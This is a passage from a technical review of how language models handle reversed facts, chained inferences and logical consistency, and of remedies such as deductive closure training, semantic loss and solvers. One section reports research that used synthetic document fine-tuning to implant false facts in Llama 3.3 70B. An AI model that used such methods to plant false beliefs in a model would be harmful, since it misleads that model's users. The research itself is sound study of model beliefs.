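As the rule became more general, the models trained from scratch got worse at applying it to stored facts. With 200,000 samples, they inferred fewer than 5% of the missing facts about people in the test paragraphs. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, because the model had to memorise many more names. Adding layers helped. They also warn that a model might complete some prompts by simple matching, because the prompts contain so few names. A sharp rise in accuracy on these prompts therefore does not by itself show that a model will draw the same conclusions from facts in its parameters.

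### Deductions from trained facts and from the prompt

Newer pre-trained models can usually reverse a fact or complete a simple deduction if the premises are in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues used this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) to separate a model's ability to reason from its ability to reason with trained facts. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on several sets of invented facts, then compared it with a model that had the facts in its prompt. They scored both models by which of several candidate statements each assigned the highest probability.

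One dataset held the celebrities from the original reversal experiment. Another contained 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". A third had 69 *syllogisms*, each with two premises that lead to a conclusion. For example, the model should infer "All troff are yomp" from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".

The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones but with nonsense words in place of the nouns, verbs and adjectives. For example, if "gruds" (dogs) are "abmes" (mammals), and abmes are "rony" (warm-blooded), then gruds are rony. The 2,200 training documents contained all the premises but left out the tested conclusions.

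| Test | Fine-tuned on the facts | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed facts about celebrities | Near zero | Near the maximum |
| Reversed nonsense comparisons | Lower | Noticeably higher |
| Separate syllogisms | Above chance | Much higher |
| Reversed facts in the linked categories | Above chance | Substantially higher |
| Categories with only one trained fact | Low | Barely higher |

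The fine-tuned model's near-zero accuracy on the celebrities is worse than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. The model always preferred names that had been training targets, whatever the description. Cross-entropy training had made those names more likely in general, and the correct name had never been a target.

The above-chance results may not come from deduction. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" just because the words are associated. The same association produces wrong answers when "all" is replaced with "some". Reversals in the linked categories may also benefit from related facts. For example, learning "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" gives a model two ways to connect eagles with birds. This is an important qualification of the reversal curse because real knowledge bases often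 contain such facts.

Having the facts in the prompt is not always an advantage. On some tests, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the larger model much worse at using a long prompt.

### Reasoning before answering

A model that can write intermediate steps may be able to recall the premises one at a time, then reason from them as if they were in the prompt. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this.

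They first fine-tuned the model on documents about two separate hierarchies of invented categories. A stronger model then supplied a few examples of useful reasoning, such as recalling related facts and checking possible answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to 974 prompts. The examples and rewards covered only one hierarchy, so the other tested whether the model had learned a general way of using stored facts.

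On syllogisms, the model did almost as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt, and its performance carried over to the second hierarchy. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning was less effective. (Adding derived facts to the training data also helped on the first hierarchy but gave no measurable gain on the second.)

Reversals remained difficult when no chain of other facts led to the answer. For the celebrities, the model had to generate a name, recall that person's description and compare it with the one in the question. When asked for the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist and many others, rejecting each in turn. This can work because the model has learned to go from names to descriptions, but it fails if the right name never comes up or if the model recalls a description wrongly. Accuracy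 was low on the first attempt but improved with more attempts, whereas ordinary fine-tuning still failed after 16.

These results concern answers that a model gives after reasoning, whereas Calanzone and colleagues measured beliefs using immediate answers. A model could therefore reach consistent answers by reasoning even if its immediate answers broke the rules.

### How one mechanism produces true and false inferences

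Fine-tuned models sometimes infer unstated facts without writing out any reasoning. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning* because the premises are not in the prompt. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same mechanism leads models to both true and false conclusions.

The study fine-tuned five open models on facts about invented people. For every person, the training data included a first fact, such as "Raul lives in Paris". For 20% of them, the data also included a second fact that went with the first, such as "Alice speaks French" for Alice, who also lives in Paris. It then tested whether the models would infer the second fact for everyone else. In other versions, the pairing was either arbitrary, with each place matched to a programming language, or wrong, with each place matched to the language of another country.

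The score is the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is best:

| Model | City and its language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
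| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models inferred the real languages almost perfectly but made the false inferences less reliably. Ranking all ten candidates at random would give an average rank of 4.5, and a model that had learned only that the answer was one of the five languages would average 2. Three of the 20 results for arbitrary or wrong pairings are no better than 2, and several others are only a little better. Still, most of the models clearly learned at least some of these patterns, sometimes from only four examples of each pairing.

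To explain this, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with a single attention layer. When two separate matrices produced the layer's output, gradient descent favoured solutions with a small *nuclear norm*, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This favours simple patterns shared between rows. A much reduced example shows the effect, with one unknown score, m:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
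|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | m |

The nuclear norm of this matrix is √(4 + (1 − m)²) if m is at most 1, and 1 + m if m is greater than 1. Its minimum is 2, at m = 1, so a model that keeps the norm small infers the missing fact. The sum of the squared entries is 3 + m², so a model that kept that sum small instead would give the missing fact a score of 0. In the experiments, a transformer that combined the two matrices into one failed to make the inference.

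The numbers would be identical if the second column were "codes in Java", because the calculation does not depend on whether living in Paris is a good reason to expect someone to speak French. The mechanism also needs several people who share the same pair of answers. This probably helps explain why it fails for the invented celebrities, who each have a unique description. However, the mechanism may be part of the reason Macaw did well on consequents about new BeliefBank entities once its training data included some labelled consequents.

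Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked which of a model's existing facts support this kind of inference. They took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then trained the model on "Paris → crab" and similar pairs, without mentioning continents, and tested whether it would answer "crab" for Munich.

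Every model learned its training pairs perfectly, but success on new places and people varied greatly between relations. The best predictor of this success was how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's internal representation of the subject before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the correlation was 0.87–0.92 in all 11 models. It was still 0.70–0.82 after adjusting for how well the model could recall the original facts, how common the subjects were, and the numbers of subjects and answers.

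A developer therefore cannot assume that a model can use a fact in new inferences just because it can recall that fact. However, this experiment did not test logical deduction. Paris and Munich share a label only because the experimenters chose to give them the same one, and a different rule could have fitted the same training pairs.

### Questions that join two facts

Joining facts is even harder. The one-layer theory predicts that a model trained separately on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" will not learn to go directly from A to C. Zhu and colleagues proved that the probability of C given A stays at or below chance, even as the probabilities of both premises approach 1. As with reversals, training on the premises does not change the weights the conclusion depends on.

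In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in natural language. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, including each person's friend and enemy. After fine-tuning on single-fact questions, a model answered at least 97% of such questions correctly, but only about 1% of two-step questions like "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?". Adding two-step questions to the fine-tuning raised accuracy on them to 8% for the people those questions covered. For people they did not cover, models with 774 million parameters did no better than the smallest ones.

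Karmim and colleagues then added two-step facts about part of the population to the pre-training data. With the best mixture, the model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about people in that group, even when the fine-tuning had not covered them. For everyone else, the figure stayed at 1%, although the model correctly answered 82% of the single-fact questions about them. None of the nine ways of presenting the added facts changed this. They conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

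A model can learn to apply a two-step rule to new people if the premises are in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested the GPT-2-style models trained on invented families on the rule that a father's father is a grandfather. Accuracy was close to 0% with 50,000 training samples and 47.6% with 100,000. Accuracy on inverse relations also rose sharply, but with less data and to a higher level. The test also leaves out the hardest part of the earlier task, recalling the two premises.

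### Why a memorised fact may be hard to use

Dai and colleagues found the same gap in larger pre-trained models. One of their biomedical questions was "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" The model had learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The models had memorised nearly all the individual facts but correctly answered only 5–18% of chained questions like this one.

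The models did much better, scoring 77–98%, when a question asked what two entities had in common, such as which protein carries both acitretin and propiolactone (ALB). They had already been trained to give the correct answer to a question about each entity separately, so they could often find it without combining the facts.

To find out why chaining failed, Dai and colleagues used a method they call *self-patching*. They copied the model's internal representation of "embryo" from one layer into another while it processed the same question. This supplied no new information, but it could make existing information available at a different stage of the calculation. The table shows accuracy on chained biomedical questions:

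| Model | No change | Written reasoning | Patch from an unrelated fact | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

They conclude that the model has often stored the information in layers where it is of little use for a second step. A transformer works through its layers in order, so if it retrieves IGFBP3 only in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that could have retrieved the drug. Some useful information was in early layers, so late retrieval is only part of the explanation.

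Further training often does not correct this, because once the model has memorised the individual facts, the gradient is too small to move the information to a more useful place. The self-patching figures are an upper limit, since choosing the best layers requires knowing the correct answers.

Dai and colleagues also tried to bring the information to the right place during training by adding a loss term that pulls the entity's middle-layer representation towards its representation in a later layer. This nearly doubled chaining accuracy in two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models, without harming recall of the single facts. The improvement supports their explanation, but the starting scores were so low that the models probably still failed most chained questions.

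The location of facts may not be the only obstacle to combining them. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B often failed to combine facts about invented entities even when the prompt contained all of them and the model had answered every sub-question correctly.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval on recent events

In some tests, fine-tuning appears to work very well on questions that require combining facts. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares it with *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The comparison used more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, which were too recent to be in the models' pre-training data. Random guessing would get 25% right.

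| Model | Original | Further training on the text | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

The high scores in the last column are not good evidence that models join separately learned facts. The supervised training used multi-step questions, not single facts. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, but both used the same short passages, so a training question could easily contain the fact a test question asked for. The fine-tuned models also had an extra output layer for choosing between the options, while the others chose by the probability of each option's letter.

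Training on the articles is closer to learning the facts and then having to combine them. It raised accuracy by only 4–7 points, while retrieval raised it by 38–43 points.

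## What can be added so that the constraints hold?

A developer can add logic to the training data, the loss or the procedure that produces the final answer. Extra data can make a model much more consistent, even on some new questions, but guarantees nothing beyond the questions the model has learned. A loss term for each rule limits how often the model breaks that rule in training, if someone has written down the right rules. A check at answer time can enforce a rule exactly, but only among the answers it compares, and it adds computation to every question. Any of these methods can make a model more consistent without making its answers correct.

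### Negated and compound questions

The simplest addition is more training questions generated from the rules, with the cross-entropy loss unchanged. If the knowledge base records that an albatross is a bird, a program can add "Is an albatross not a bird?" with the answer "no" and "Is an albatross an animal?" with the answer "yes".

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, used this approach on facts from knowledge graphs, which are databases of subject–relation–object triples. They fine-tuned three small models on true facts, false versions of them, and pairs of facts joined by "and" or "or". Since correct answers obey every valid rule, they trained for accuracy and expected consistency to follow. All the training data came from one graph, Freebase. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

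| Test questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase, fact and its negation | 87% | 97% | 76% | 94% |
| Freebase, "and" | 39% | 87% | 47% | 86% |
| Freebase, "or" | 78% | 81% | 83% | 77% |
| NELL, fact and its negation | 71% | 94% | 44% | 88% |
| NELL, "and" | 26% | 81% | 71% | 91% |
| NELL, "or" | 75% | 73% | 95% | 78% |

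Averaged over all models and datasets, accuracy rose from 69% to 88% and consistency from 74% to 88%. The gains on NELL, a graph not used in training, suggest that the models learned something general about the task.

The drop in consistency on "or" questions may be a smaller loss than it looks. If each fact in a pair is true half the time, a model that answers "yes" to every compound question gets 25% of the "and" questions and 75% of the "or" questions right. The original model scored 26% and 75% on NELL, so its 95% consistency on "or" questions probably came from answering "yes" almost every time.

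Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude about the baseline. The prompt contained relevant facts from the graph, so the models had to read them rather than recall them. Ghosh and colleagues also negated facts by swapping their objects, for example by replacing Hanoi with another place as the capital of Vietnam, so the models never had to deal with the word "not".

For the smaller models, instructions in the prompt did not work as well as fine-tuning. Llama 2 13B's consistency on simple Freebase facts was 81% originally, 79% with instructions and 86% after fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues report that instructions tend to be enough for GPT-4o and Llama 2 70B.

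### The same rule in different words

A model can learn to apply a rule in one form but fail to apply it in an equivalent one. "If Carlos is good at soccer, he joins the club" is equivalent to "Carlos is not good at soccer, or he joins the club", a rewriting that logicians call *material implication*.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,500 reasoning problems with if-then rules. They then gave it 900 new problems, each in its original form and in several equivalent ones. The model changed its answer in 25.7% of cases when the rules were rewritten by material implication.

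Their remedy, LoGIST, reduced this to 20.1%. It converts each problem into a decision diagram, a graph that is the same for all equivalent versions of the problem. A small network encodes the graph as a vector, and extra attention layers added to the language model let it use that vector as it reasons. LoGIST adds about 3% more parameters and makes generation about 2% slower.

Accuracy improved much less, from 58.8% to 60.4% on the problems rewritten by material implication. LoGIST helped more when Liu and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning. It cut the share of changed answers from 31.5% to 15.3% with one algorithm and from 38.1% to 19.9% with another. Without LoGIST, both models were less consistent than the one trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

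Supplying the diagram as text in the prompt did not work. On problems that mixed several kinds of rewriting, it raised the share of changed answers from 19.0% to 21.3%. The model apparently needs to learn how to use the extra information.

### Letting the model derive its own training data

Writing out consequences by hand is slow, and a language model can often see that one statement follows from another even if it would not have produced the second statement unprompted. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, use this to generate training data. Their method starts from a set of seed statements, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself, and has three steps:

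1. The model writes statements that each seed implies and statements that contradict it.
2. The model gives each statement a probability of being true. A program then picks the most probable set of truth values that respects all the implications and contradictions.
3. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the statements marked true. For true/false tasks, the statements marked false also become training examples, with "false" as the answer.

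Suppose the seed is "Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan", with a probability of 0.9, and the model also generated "Meiji was the last Japanese emperor", with a probability of 0.6. Each looks true on its own, but they contradict each other, so at most one can be accepted. Accepting the first and rejecting the second scores highest, at 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The reverse scores 0.06, and rejecting both scores 0.04.

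If the seeds come from a trusted source, their truth values are fixed and the program only has to discard statements that conflict with them. In a test of this approach on reversed facts, Llama 2 7B could name the child of a given parent in 2.2% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning on sentences naming a celebrity's parent. Deductive closure training raised this to 48.3%, but accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. For facts that link a name to a description, accuracy in the reverse direction reached only 10.7% or 15.7%, depending on whether the name or the description came first in training.

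The method also helped with questions that combine a new fact with older knowledge. When Akyürek and colleagues taught the model ten new facts, it answered 0.7% of such questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.7% after the best version of their method. With 1,000 new facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%.

The evidence on contradictions is weaker. Akyürek and colleagues tested a model on 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". For this test, they trained the model only on statements it had generated itself. The third column below, which is not in the paper, follows from the reported accuracy, because a model that gives both claims the same label gets exactly one right.

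| Training | Both labelled true | Both labelled false | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (solved examples in the prompt) | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% |
| Seeds and contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% |

The full method cut the share of pairs in which the model labelled both claims true from 34.4% to 19.2%, but training on the seeds alone did nearly as well. The model also labelled both claims false more often, so the share of pairs with matching labels fell only from 52.8% to 46.8%. Both claims can be false here, because Zendaya could have been raised somewhere else, but rejecting both would be a contradiction if the second claim were the negation of the first.

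Akyürek and colleagues prove a guarantee about accuracy, not consistency. Let p be the model's original probability of answering a question correctly. Suppose that at least a share r of the seeds is correct, and that seeing a correct related fact raises the model's probability of the right answer to at least p/r on average. A model trained to convergence on the generated data then gives the right answer a probability of at least r × p/r = p. If 80% of the seeds are correct, a correct seed has to raise the probability to at least 1.25 times its original value, on average. These conditions are hard to check for a particular question, and the method covers only direct implications, not chains of them.

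### Varied documents

A developer can also replace short questions with long and varied texts. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains a model on thousands of generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that assume a fact is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to teach Llama 3.3 70B false facts, one at a time, then tested how much each fact affected the model's other answers.

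They began with a description of a world in which the fact was true, including supporting evidence and likely consequences. A language model turned this description into 40,000 documents, and they mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the trained model would not bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. The training loss was cross-entropy on the text.

After learning the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model used the higher temperature in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Other tests covered direct consequences, such as safety rules in bakery kitchens, or required rough estimates several steps removed from the fact. For most of the 24 facts, the model's answers were usually consistent with the false version. A model that had learned a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely we are to find planets around other stars.

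Slocum and colleagues found that the documents' variety was a major reason for this spread, since training on paraphrases of the description worked less well. The description included some of the tested consequences, so the documents may have stated them. The results are therefore good evidence that consequences can follow from training on rich text, but weaker evidence that the model deduced them.

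Facts that conflicted with basic knowledge took hold less firmly. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. The model could therefore affirm or deny the same statement depending on the task, and the extra training would need to remove this kind of inconsistency.

The method also needs a lot of training data, at 40,000 documents per fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per fact and a single epoch. It also tested a version with 200–500 documents per fact and the fact itself in the prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model alone, but the model gave up the fact more easily when a user argued against it over several turns.

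### A loss for each rule

Extra data affect consistency only through the answers to individual questions. The semantic loss that Calanzone and colleagues used on BeliefBank instead penalises combinations of answers that break a rule. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced it for neural networks in general. For a rule α, the loss is

L(α) = −log P(α)

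where P(α) is the probability that the rule holds if we draw each truth value independently, using the model's probabilities.

Take the rule that if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the antecedent and 0.3 for the consequent. There are four possible combinations:

| Bird | Animal | Probability | Rule holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | Yes |
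| True | False | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | No |
| False | True | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | Yes |
| False | False | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | Yes |

The rule holds with probability 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.37, so the loss is 0.99. If the model answers "yes" to a statement with probability 0.9 and to its negation with probability 0.8, the negation rule holds with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the loss is 1.35.

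A low semantic loss limits how many rules the model's answers can violate. Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever its probability is above 0.5. If it gives the same answer to a statement and its negation, the negation rule holds with probability at most 0.5, and the loss is at least 0.693. If it affirms an antecedent and denies the consequent, the implication holds with probability at most 0.75, and the loss is at least 0.288. An average loss of 0.02 therefore means that the model violates at most 2.9% of the negation rules, or at most 7.0% of the implications. As with cross-entropy, this guarantee covers only the rules in the training data.

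### Giving up the antecedent

Training can reduce the implication loss either by raising the probability of the consequent or by lowering that of the antecedent. In the albatross example, raising the probability of "animal" from 0.3 to 0.92 would cut the loss from 0.99 to about 0.07. Lowering the probability of "bird" from 0.9 to 0.1 would reduce the loss by almost as much, but the model would then assign a low probability to the true statement that an albatross is a bird.

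The gradient shows which of these is more likely. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the antecedent and the consequent, and suppose that the two questions share no features. One gradient step with learning rate η changes their "yes" scores by

antecedent: −η p₁(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/P(α)
consequent: +η p₁p₂(1 − p₂)/P(α)

The fall in the antecedent's score and the rise in the consequent's are in the ratio (1 − p₁) to p₂. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.3, the consequent's score rises three times as much as the antecedent's falls. If p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.2, the antecedent's score falls twice as much as the consequent's rises. The step lowers the antecedent's score more than it raises the consequent's whenever p₁ + p₂ is less than 1, so a model that is unsure of its facts may become consistent by denying them.

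Calanzone and colleagues prevent this by fixing the antecedent's truth value whenever the knowledge base records it. If the antecedent is true, only the first row of the table is allowed, and the loss becomes

−log(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.105 + 1.204 = 1.309

In this case, the semantic loss reduces to cross-entropy on both facts. Lowering the probability of "bird" to 0.1 would now raise the loss to 3.51.

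The semantic loss should therefore be compared with the baseline trained on consequents labelled by applying the rules. It has an advantage over this baseline when the knowledge base does not contain the answer. For example, the knowledge base may not record whether Ron Konopka was left-handed, but a semantic loss can still train the model to give opposite answers to that question and its negation.

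### Uncertainty and wrong rules

When neither answer has a label, however, the loss also pushes the model towards certainty without any evidence about which answer is right. If a model gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.3 to its negation, its probabilities are coherent and its most likely answers are consistent. But the rule holds with a probability of only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which gives a loss of 0.54. At 0.99 and 0.01, the loss falls to 0.02.

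The cause is the assumption that the truth values are independent. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a traffic light whose red and green lamps must never be on together. The loss reaches its minimum only if the model assigns zero probability to a particular lamp being on. The model cannot represent the sensible view that either lamp may be on, but never both.

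*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes the wider conclusion. It traces the problem to a non-standard version of the semantic loss that leaves out negative examples, and its experiments suggest that assuming independence helps learning. The calculation for a single unlabelled pair is correct either way. The dispute is over how much this matters in normal training, where other examples provide evidence. It probably matters little for BeliefBank, because most of the facts have labels.

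A semantic loss also needs correct rules. Training on BeliefBank's rule that dogs have tails, for example, would push the model to say that a tailless dog has a tail. Calanzone and colleagues warn that wrong or conflicting rules can harm both consistency and fluency.

Asking the model questions usually takes more computation than calculating the loss. The number of true-false combinations doubles with each statement added to a rule, but software can compile the rule into a compact circuit. On BeliefBank, compiling a rule and calculating its loss took 2.5 milliseconds. The combined loss for negation and implication needs four answers per rule. Unless the software reuses answers, one pass through BeliefBank's 14,005 training rules therefore takes about 56,000 questions, compared with 1,072 for the baseline.

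The combined loss improved negation consistency less on other data than on BeliefBank. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 1,227 rules about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 rules that were more specific. Its F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.72, but its negation consistency rose only from 0.26 to 0.42.

They also tested the BeliefBank models on chains of implications from EntailmentBank. Training on implications made the model more consistent on chains of every length, while training on negation alone did not help. All the statements in these chains are true, though, so a model that affirmed everything would get a perfect score.

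### Correcting answers with a solver

The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and correct its answers. Kassner and colleagues did this with a *weighted MaxSAT solver*, a program that looks for the truth values with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for changing an answer is the model's confidence in that answer multiplied by a constant, and the penalty for breaking a rule is the rule's weight.

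In one of their examples, the model affirmed that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence in these answers was 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and let the constant be 1. Suppose also that there are two rules, each with a weight of 1: every tree is a plant, and no plant is a vertebrate. These are the main options:

| Plant | Tree | Vertebrate | Answers changed | Rules broken | Total penalty |
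|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| True | True | False | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| False | True | True | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| False | False | True | 0.9 + 0.8 | 0 | 1.7 |

The other four combinations have penalties between 1.5 and 2.6. The solver therefore marks "a pine is a vertebrate" as false, which is correct. Marking "a pine is a plant" as false would bring a higher penalty, because the solver would also have to mark "a pine is a tree" as false or break another rule.

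The rules can be broken. If the rule about plants and vertebrates had a weight of only 0.5, leaving the contradiction in place would carry the lowest penalty. A developer can guarantee that the final answers obey a set of compatible rules by giving those rules very large weights, but then a single bad rule can overturn many correct answers.

The solver raised Macaw's F1 score on BeliefBank from 0.69 to 0.86 and its implication consistency from 0.73 to 0.96. It also introduced some new errors. For example, Macaw had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because several weak rules, triggered by beliefs such as "rats catch mice" and "rats have tails", had a combined weight greater than the model's confidence in its answer.

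Kassner and colleagues also tried including the model's earlier answers in its prompts. Macaw wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but answered correctly when the prompt included "Swallows are not fish". Adding the three most relevant earlier answers to each prompt raised F1 to 0.80 and consistency to 0.81 without the solver. But an earlier mistake could spread. With "A poodle is not a mammal" in the prompt, the model answered that a poodle is not a dog.

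Hand-written rules are available for only a few subjects. Mitchell and colleagues' system, ConCoRD, instead estimates rules with a second model trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The solver then maximises a product instead of minimising a sum. Each chosen answer multiplies the product by its odds, p/(1 − p), and each violated relation multiplies it by one minus the second model's confidence in that relation.

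For example, suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to Tbilisi and 0.45 to Kabul as the capital of Afghanistan, and 0.9 to Tbilisi as the capital of Georgia. Choosing Tbilisi for both gives a product of odds of 1.22 × 9 = 11. If the second model assigns a 95% probability to the two answers contradicting each other, this score falls to 11 × 0.05 = 0.55. Choosing Kabul for Afghanistan and Tbilisi for Georgia gives 0.82 × 9 = 7.4, so ConCoRD changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul.

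ConCoRD raised Macaw-Large's F1 score on BeliefBank from 0.83 to 0.91 and its consistency from 0.84 to 0.92. With BeliefBank's own rules in place of the estimated ones, consistency was slightly higher, at 0.93, but F1 was only 0.86, perhaps because some of the rules have exceptions.

ConCoRD's main drawback is the extra computation it needs for every batch of questions. BeliefBank has about 149 test statements per entity, so the second model has to judge about 22,000 ordered pairs for each entity. In tests by Calanzone and colleagues, ConCoRD took 3,669 seconds, compared with 2,405 for a model trained with the semantic loss. ConCoRD also needs some labelled data to decide how much to trust each model, and the best choice of second model varied between tasks.

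### Asking about the negation as well

A system can also check a single answer by asking the model about the negation. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, developed a method for problems where the model has to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given some premises. If a conclusion is true, its negation is false, and if one is unknown, so is the other. The method works as follows:

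1. Ask the model about the conclusion and about its negation. If one answer is "true" and the other "false", accept them.
2. If either answer is "unknown", ask that question again and tell the model to use "unknown" only if the premises lack a necessary fact.
3. If just one answer is still "unknown", infer it from the other.
4. If both are still "unknown", ask whether the premises entail the conclusion and whether they entail its negation, allowing only "yes" or "no". Settle on "true" or "false" if exactly one answer is "yes", and otherwise on "unknown".
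5. If both answers are "true" or both are "false", use another prompt to choose between them.

The test used 204 logic problems written in formal notation, so that a program could negate each conclusion by putting "NOT" in front of it. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the gain came from problems that the models had labelled "unknown" even though they had an answer. Claude also gave a definite answer more often when there was none, 21 times instead of 13.

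The method averaged between four and five calls per problem. Huang and colleagues did not compare it with asking the original question the same number of times and taking a majority vote, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls rather than the logic. They also told the models to answer without written reasoning, which probably lowered the starting scores. Negating a sentence correctly would be harder in ordinary language.

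### Separate calls and false answers

Calanzone and colleagues point out that a solver can make facts consistent within one call but not across calls. Suppose the solver rejects "A pine is a vertebrate" because the same call includes "A pine is a plant". If a user later asks only whether a pine is a vertebrate, the solver has nothing to compare the answer with, so the system returns the model's original "yes". The negation method has a similar gap, because separate runs on a conclusion and its negation can produce incompatible answers.

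Kassner and colleagues add a memory that stores every answer, and they run the solver over the whole collection after each batch of questions. This keeps the stored answers largely consistent, but the system may reverse an answer it has already given to a user.

Another way to preserve corrections is to train the model on them, as deductive closure training does. Akyürek and colleagues tested this on 1,371 claims about people, places and other entities, and found that using the corrected answers directly gave 77.7% accuracy, while fine-tuning on the generated statements gave 85.5%. But fine-tuning only on claims related to the test claims, with no implications or contradictions, gave 84.5%, so the implications and contradictions seem to have added only about one percentage point.

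None of these checks shows whether a consistent set of answers is true. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 13B's consistency on NELL questions of the form "p and (q or r)" rose from 75% to 85%, while its accuracy fell from 42% to 38%. A solver can even reduce accuracy if the model is confident in a wrong answer. If the model's confidence that a pine is a vertebrate had been 0.95, and its confidence that a pine is a plant and a tree only 0.3 each, the penalty for rejecting "vertebrate" would be 0.95, and the penalty for rejecting both "plant" and "tree" only 0.6. The solver would then output that a pine is a vertebrate and neither a plant nor a tree, which breaks no rule, but all three answers are wrong.
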